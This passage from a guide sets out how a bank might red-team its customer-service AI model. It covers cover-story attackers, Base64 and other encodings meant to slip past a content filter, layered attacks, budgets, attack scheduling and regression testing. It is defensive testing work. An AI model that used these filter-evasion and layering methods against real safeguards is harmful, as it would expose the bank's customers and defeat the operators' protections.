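The choice of goals comes before the choice of attacker. Promptfoo calls the description of the application the most important part of a test's configuration, and recommends adding the organization's own rules. For the bank, "give a second late-fee refund in one year" is a better goal than "break company policy" because it defines success precisely for both the attacker and the judge.

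The bank should test the assistant with its tools attached, since the model can't issue a refund without them. Strands Agents' *Red teaming* gives the same advice. But the test should use a copy of the assistant in which refunds and address changes are simulated, so that a successful attack doesn't move money.

A simulated copy also helps with a default setting in Strands that stops its version of Crescendo as soon as the target uses any tool, even to look something up. If the bank's assistant checks the customer's account before its first reply, the attack ends before any escalation. Strands Agents recommends turning the setting off when tools only read data and leaving it on when they take real actions. The bank's assistant has both kinds of tool, so the tester should turn the setting off only on the simulated copy.

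### Natural language on every goal

The natural-language attacker goes first because capable attackers mostly used cover stories and rewording in the documented cases. It should cover every goal because the bank can't tell in advance which rule will fail against a good cover story.

Because multi-turn attacks are expensive, Promptfoo recommends running them on fewer tests. The bank can save money and still test every goal by first sending each goal as a plain request. If the assistant fails one, the bank should fix that failure before paying for a ten-turn attack on the same goal.

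Customer-service assistants also ask questions, and an attacker that ignores them may waste its turns. Promptfoo has an option, off by default, that detects and answers these questions. It adds model calls, so the bank should turn it on only if the transcripts show conversations stalling.

A test suite can skip the multi-turn run if the application handles each message separately, like a tool that summarizes one document at a time. A single-turn attacker such as Meta suits that kind of application better.

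### Fixed encodings as a check on the filter

Fixed encodings need little compute because software applies them without an attacker model. Few will breach a strong model, but they can show whether the filter can decode the same text as the model. The tester should therefore check the filter's log as well as the final reply.

Fox (2025), in *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, shows why. Fox, who works at Microsoft, attacked a demonstration shopping assistant that ran GPT-4o mini behind Microsoft's content filter, and no attack succeeded. The filter blocked many of the attacks, and the model refused those that got through, which were mostly ones that software had transformed. The 0% success rate hid a gap in the filter that might matter if the shop later chose a weaker model.

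About 40 goals in three encodings, plus some harmless messages in the same encodings, should be enough for the bank. It can skip this step if it has no filter or if its software rejects all encoded text. In the second case, it should still send a few encoded messages to confirm that the software rejects them.

### Techniques where they matter most

Goblin should run on severe goals because even an unlikely failure there could be very harmful. It should also run on goals where the model would comply without the filter, because any disguise that the model can decode and the filter can't may be enough for the attack to succeed.

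To find them, the bank can resend the plain requests with the filter switched off. For example, if the model refuses to disclose a stranger's transactions but explains how to commit a particular fraud, the fraud goal depends on the filter and should get a Goblin run, even if the bank considers it less severe than the disclosure.

A test suite still needs this run even if it includes a large collection of multi-turn attacks. *MultiBreak* contains 5,796 examples of multi-turn escalation but only 34 of obfuscation and encoding, so an assistant could pass nearly the whole benchmark without facing many disguised requests.

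Promptfoo applies each strategy to all of a test's plugins unless the tester restricts it, so the bank has to limit Goblin to the chosen goals. The bank can leave out minor goals that the model refuses without help from the filter. It can also leave out actions that tool permissions make impossible, if ordinary software tests have confirmed that the permissions work.

### Layered attacks on a few goals

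Layering combines attacks in one message. For example, Hydra might write a persuasive message that software encodes before the target sees it. In Promptfoo's *Layer Strategy*, the conversational attacker has to come first, because encoding first would scramble the goal the attacker receives instead of the messages it sends.

A layered attack can find failures that separate runs miss. Suppose the bank's filter blocks false hardship stories in plain text but can't decode Base64, while the model refuses a bare request in Base64 but complies when the request comes with a hardship story. Either attack fails alone, but a hardship story encoded in Base64 gets past both safeguards. *STACK* (2025) developed attacks against each safeguard in turn and combined them, which defeated a layered defense on 71% of harmful requests. Some of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected also combine several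 techniques.

However, most combinations add nothing. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple transformations on 520 harmful prompts. Depending on the model, only 5–14% of the pairs kept both transformations intact and beat each one used alone. Obfuscating the text first usually left nothing usable for the second transformation. Fictional framing, the strongest single technique, generally did worse when combined with another. No pair helped on all three models tested, which were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek that are now old.

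Combinations do better when an attacker searches for them. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had a coding agent improve an attack program over 30 rounds against GPT-4.1. When the agent could only add separate techniques to a library, an average of 64% of attacks succeeded in the later rounds. When it could rewrite the whole program, it invented eight ways of fusing techniques, and the average was 79%. The agent also changed how the program matched techniques to types of harm, so fusion may not explain the whole gain.

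The bank should therefore use its own results to choose which attacks to layer. Good candidates for layering are goals where encoded requests pass the filter but the model refuses them, and where persuasion works on the model when the filter is off. Ten such goals are enough for a first run. If the separate attacks are still finding severe failures, the bank should fix those before layering attacks.

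When a layered attack succeeds, the failure is harder to diagnose because the story, the encoding, or only the combination may have caused it. Promptfoo advises testing each step alone before combining them. If the bank hasn't done so, it can remove one layer at a time and repeat the attack, as in the four-way test of plain, persuasive, encoded and combined requests.

A failed layered attack is also hard to interpret, because the model may have lost track of the request. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026) found that adding a few harmless tasks to a harmful request often got an answer when a direct request had failed. With more tasks, though, several models carried out the original request less faithfully.

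When Fox tested the shopping assistant with a weaker model, attacks that combined rewording with an encoding succeeded 3 times in 16, compared with 2 in 24 for simple encodings alone. These counts are too small to show a difference. One of the three combined-attack successes was also dubious. When asked how to make a gun, the assistant recommended a GPS navigator and added that it wasn't suitable for making a gun. A person should read every apparent success from a combined attack before anyone tries to fix it.

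### What this costs the bank

Suppose the bank has 200 goals, of which 40 are severe. Each turn takes three model calls, one each to the attacker, the target and the judge. A ten-turn conversation takes up to 30 calls, so running one natural-language conversation for each goal takes up to 6,000. Plain requests and fixed encodings need two calls each because no attacker model writes them.

| Test | Calculation | Maximum calls |
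|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 200 goals × 2 calls | 400 |
| Natural-language attacker | 200 goals × 10 turns × 3 calls | 6,000 |
| Fixed encodings | 40 goals × 3 encodings × 2 calls | 240 |
| Harmless encoded messages | 20 messages × 3 encodings × 2 calls | 120 |
| Adversarial-technique attacker | 40 goals × 10 turns × 3 calls | 1,200 |
| Layered attacks | 10 goals × 10 turns × 3 calls | 300 |
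| Total | | 8,260 |

Early successes reduce these numbers, since most attackers stop at the first breach. Backtracking increases them. If every conversation used ten backtracks on top of its ten turns, the natural-language run would take 12,000 calls. Some tools also make extra calls. Strands Agents checks whether the attacker model has refused its role in each message, which would add as many as 2,000 calls to the same run. The check is worthwhile because without it, the target might respond harmlessly to the attacker's refusal and appear to have resisted an attack.

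Calls also differ in price, because the target processes the whole conversation again on every turn. In a ten-turn conversation, it processes the first message ten times, the second nine times, and so on, for a total of 55, compared with 10 for ten separate messages. A long conversation can therefore cost several times as much as the same number of single-turn attempts.

### Where the next 1,200 calls should go

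After the first natural-language run, the bank could use 1,200 calls to run Goblin against the 40 severe goals or to run Hydra against them again.

Repeating Hydra may be worthwhile, because *MT-JailBench* found that repeated tries with one fixed strategy could rival methods that generate different strategies, if the attacker wrote good messages and retried at the right times. But that comparison covered only natural-language attackers, so it doesn't show that more persuasion can replace encodings or puzzles.

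The bank can find out by splitting its budget between the two attackers. It picks 20 of the severe goals at random and runs both attackers on them, at 600 calls each. Cutting every conversation to five turns would cover all 40 goals on the same budget, but would disadvantage gradual escalation.

The team then counts only failures that the first run missed, and each underlying weakness only once. Before the test, it should also agree on how much each kind of failure matters, for example 10 points for a large wrongful refund and 100 for a method that exposes any customer's records. Suppose Hydra breaches three new goals, all by using the same hardship story to get large refunds, and Goblin breaches one by extracting a stranger's transactions. Hydra has found one weakness worth 10 points, and Goblin has found one worth 100. The team should use its next calls to run Goblin on the other 20 severe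 goals.

That decision is provisional because the numbers are small. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 25% with one success on 20 goals, and from 3% to 38% with three. If the scores are close, the bank should choose the second natural-language run, because its attacks are closer to what real attackers have mostly done and the failures it finds are easier to diagnose.

If neither attacker finds anything new, up to about 14% of severe goals could still be vulnerable to either one. Another automated run might find some of them, but the money may be better spent on human testers or a new list of goals.

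A bank that tests often could use a more systematic method called Thompson sampling, one of the four that *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* compares. The program keeps two numbers for each attack, α for successes and β for failures. If *p* is the attack's past success rate, they start at:

α = 5*p* + 1 and β = 5(1 − *p*) + 1

For an attack that used to succeed 40% of the time, α is 3 and β is 4, so its estimated success rate is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. One more success would raise the estimate to 4 ÷ 8, or 50%, and one more failure would lower it to 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. Before each goal, the program draws a random success rate for each attack from the range that is plausible given its α and β, then tries the attack with the highest draw first. Strong attacks usually go first, but weak or little-tested ones sometimes do too.

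In one test in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Thompson sampling raised attack success by 37% compared with giving every jailbreak equal weight. The standard method rewards any success, so it may keep choosing an attack that exposes the same weakness each time. To find different weaknesses, the bank would need to count only new ones as successes.

### Repair, rerun and keep the failure

When the bank finds a breach, it should repair the weakness, repeat the attack, and keep the attack as a regression test to check that the fault hasn't returned. SC Media quotes a paper that calls repeated rounds of red-teaming and repair "break-fix cycles".

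*LLM red teaming* (2026), a guide from Braintrust, which sells software for running such tests, recommends saving the attack exactly as the tester sent it, including its spacing, encoding, conversation history and tool responses. The bank also has to define what a safe reply would be. It should then compare versions of the assistant case by case, because two versions can have the same pass rate but fail different attacks.

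If an attack fails in one rerun after a repair, that is weak evidence that the repair worked. An attack that succeeded in three of ten runs before the repair would fail in a single rerun 70% of the time even if nothing had changed, but it would fail ten times in a row only 2.8% of the time.

A saved conversation also becomes less useful once the assistant changes, because the attacker's later messages respond to replies the assistant may no longer give. The bank should replay the saved conversation and also run a new adaptive attack with the same goal. If the replayed attack fails but the new one succeeds, the repair has probably blocked one wording and left the weakness in place.

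Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy* automates part of this by adding past failures to later scans, but it doesn't guarantee that every old failure runs again. In its example, the program combines five new tests with the old failures and keeps the five it rates as most relevant. It also identifies the target by its label, so if the bank relabels the assistant when it changes the model, the program won't find the old failures when they matter most. Severe failures therefore belong in a separate set that always runs in full.

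### How much testing each level of exposure needs

The table applies this procedure to the four levels of exposure. The limits and intervals are judgments that no study has tested, so the bank should adjust them to its own losses and traffic.

| Exposure | Tests before release | What blocks the release | When to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Natural language on every goal; hostile instructions in pasted text; encodings if there is a filter | A breach of a severe goal | New model, filter or tool; an attack in the logs |
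| Verified customers | Add techniques on severe goals and goals that rely on the filter; a few layered attacks | Also the return of any repaired failure | The same, and every three months |
| Anonymous public | Add several new chats for every goal | Also any goal breached in more than one chat in ten | The same, and every month |
| Public and worth attacking for money | Add second runs of both attackers, layered attacks on more severe goals, and human testers | Also any severe finding by a human tester that nobody has retested | The same, with severe goals every week |

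The bank's assistant starts in the second row and moves straight to the last if its logs show a coordinated attack.

A person should confirm a breach before it blocks a release, because judges raise false alarms. When Gautam and colleagues compared their three-judge panel with human labels, about a third of the replies it flagged weren't harmful. The panel's instructions had led it to treat discussing a forbidden subject as helping with it. With new instructions, the share of correct flags rose from 66.5% to 91.3%, but the share of harmful replies the panel caught fell from 90.6% to 86.0%.

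How much of the suite to rerun depends on what changed. A team should rerun the whole suite for a new model, even if the vendor presents it as a small update, because it may be weaker than the old one, as Fable 5.1 was against persuasion in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. It should also do so after a change of settings, such as turning reasoning off, given the gap that Conley and Chang measured.

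After changing a filter, the bank should rerun the encodings, Goblin, the layered attacks and the harmless messages. It can leave out natural-language tests of goals that the model protects without the filter. When the assistant gets a new tool, the bank should add new goals before new attacks, because the old list can't include actions the assistant couldn't take before. For example, if the assistant can now raise a card's spending limit, someone has to decide which increases are forbidden.

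An attack in the logs should become a regression test even if it failed. The bank should then run the same kind of attacker on similar goals. For example, if someone tried to get a refund through a puzzle, Goblin should also try to get an address changed.

Scheduled tests are useful because a vendor may change a hosted model even when the bank changes nothing. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* describes a service that runs larger tests before release and repeats tests at set intervals afterward. Running the full suite after every small edit to the assistant's instructions would be slow and expensive, so the bank can instead rerun the saved severe failures and a random sample of the other goals.

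### Where people are still needed

Automated attackers no longer need a human expert to produce many breaches. Without one, they drew more than 3,000 confirmed harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and the two Fable models. The full run that produced *AUTORISE*'s two sets of attack prompts cost $116 and took about 15 hours. It is therefore rarely worth paying people to try hundreds of variations of the same story.

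People are more useful than attacker models for deciding what to attack. An employee who handles refund disputes may know that a closed account resets the yearly limit, or that two departments define hardship differently. An attacker model can't use either fact unless someone includes it in the application's description.

Human testers can also work outside the chat window. A criminal might phone a branch to learn how staff describe an exception, use those words with the assistant, and then open a second account to repeat the trick. Hydra and Goblin test only the conversation with the assistant. A person has to notice that the phone line and the chat together create a weakness, even if the bank later automates the test.

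Skilled people may also find new kinds of disguise. The expert testers whose jailbreaks Zhu and colleagues studied worked through Anthropic's bug bounty program and government institutes in the UK and US. The bank can't easily hire people with that experience for every release. They would be most useful after a major change to the model or filter, once the bank has used automated tests to remove the easy failures. The bank can then add each successful attack they find to the regression set and rerun it at every later release without the testers.
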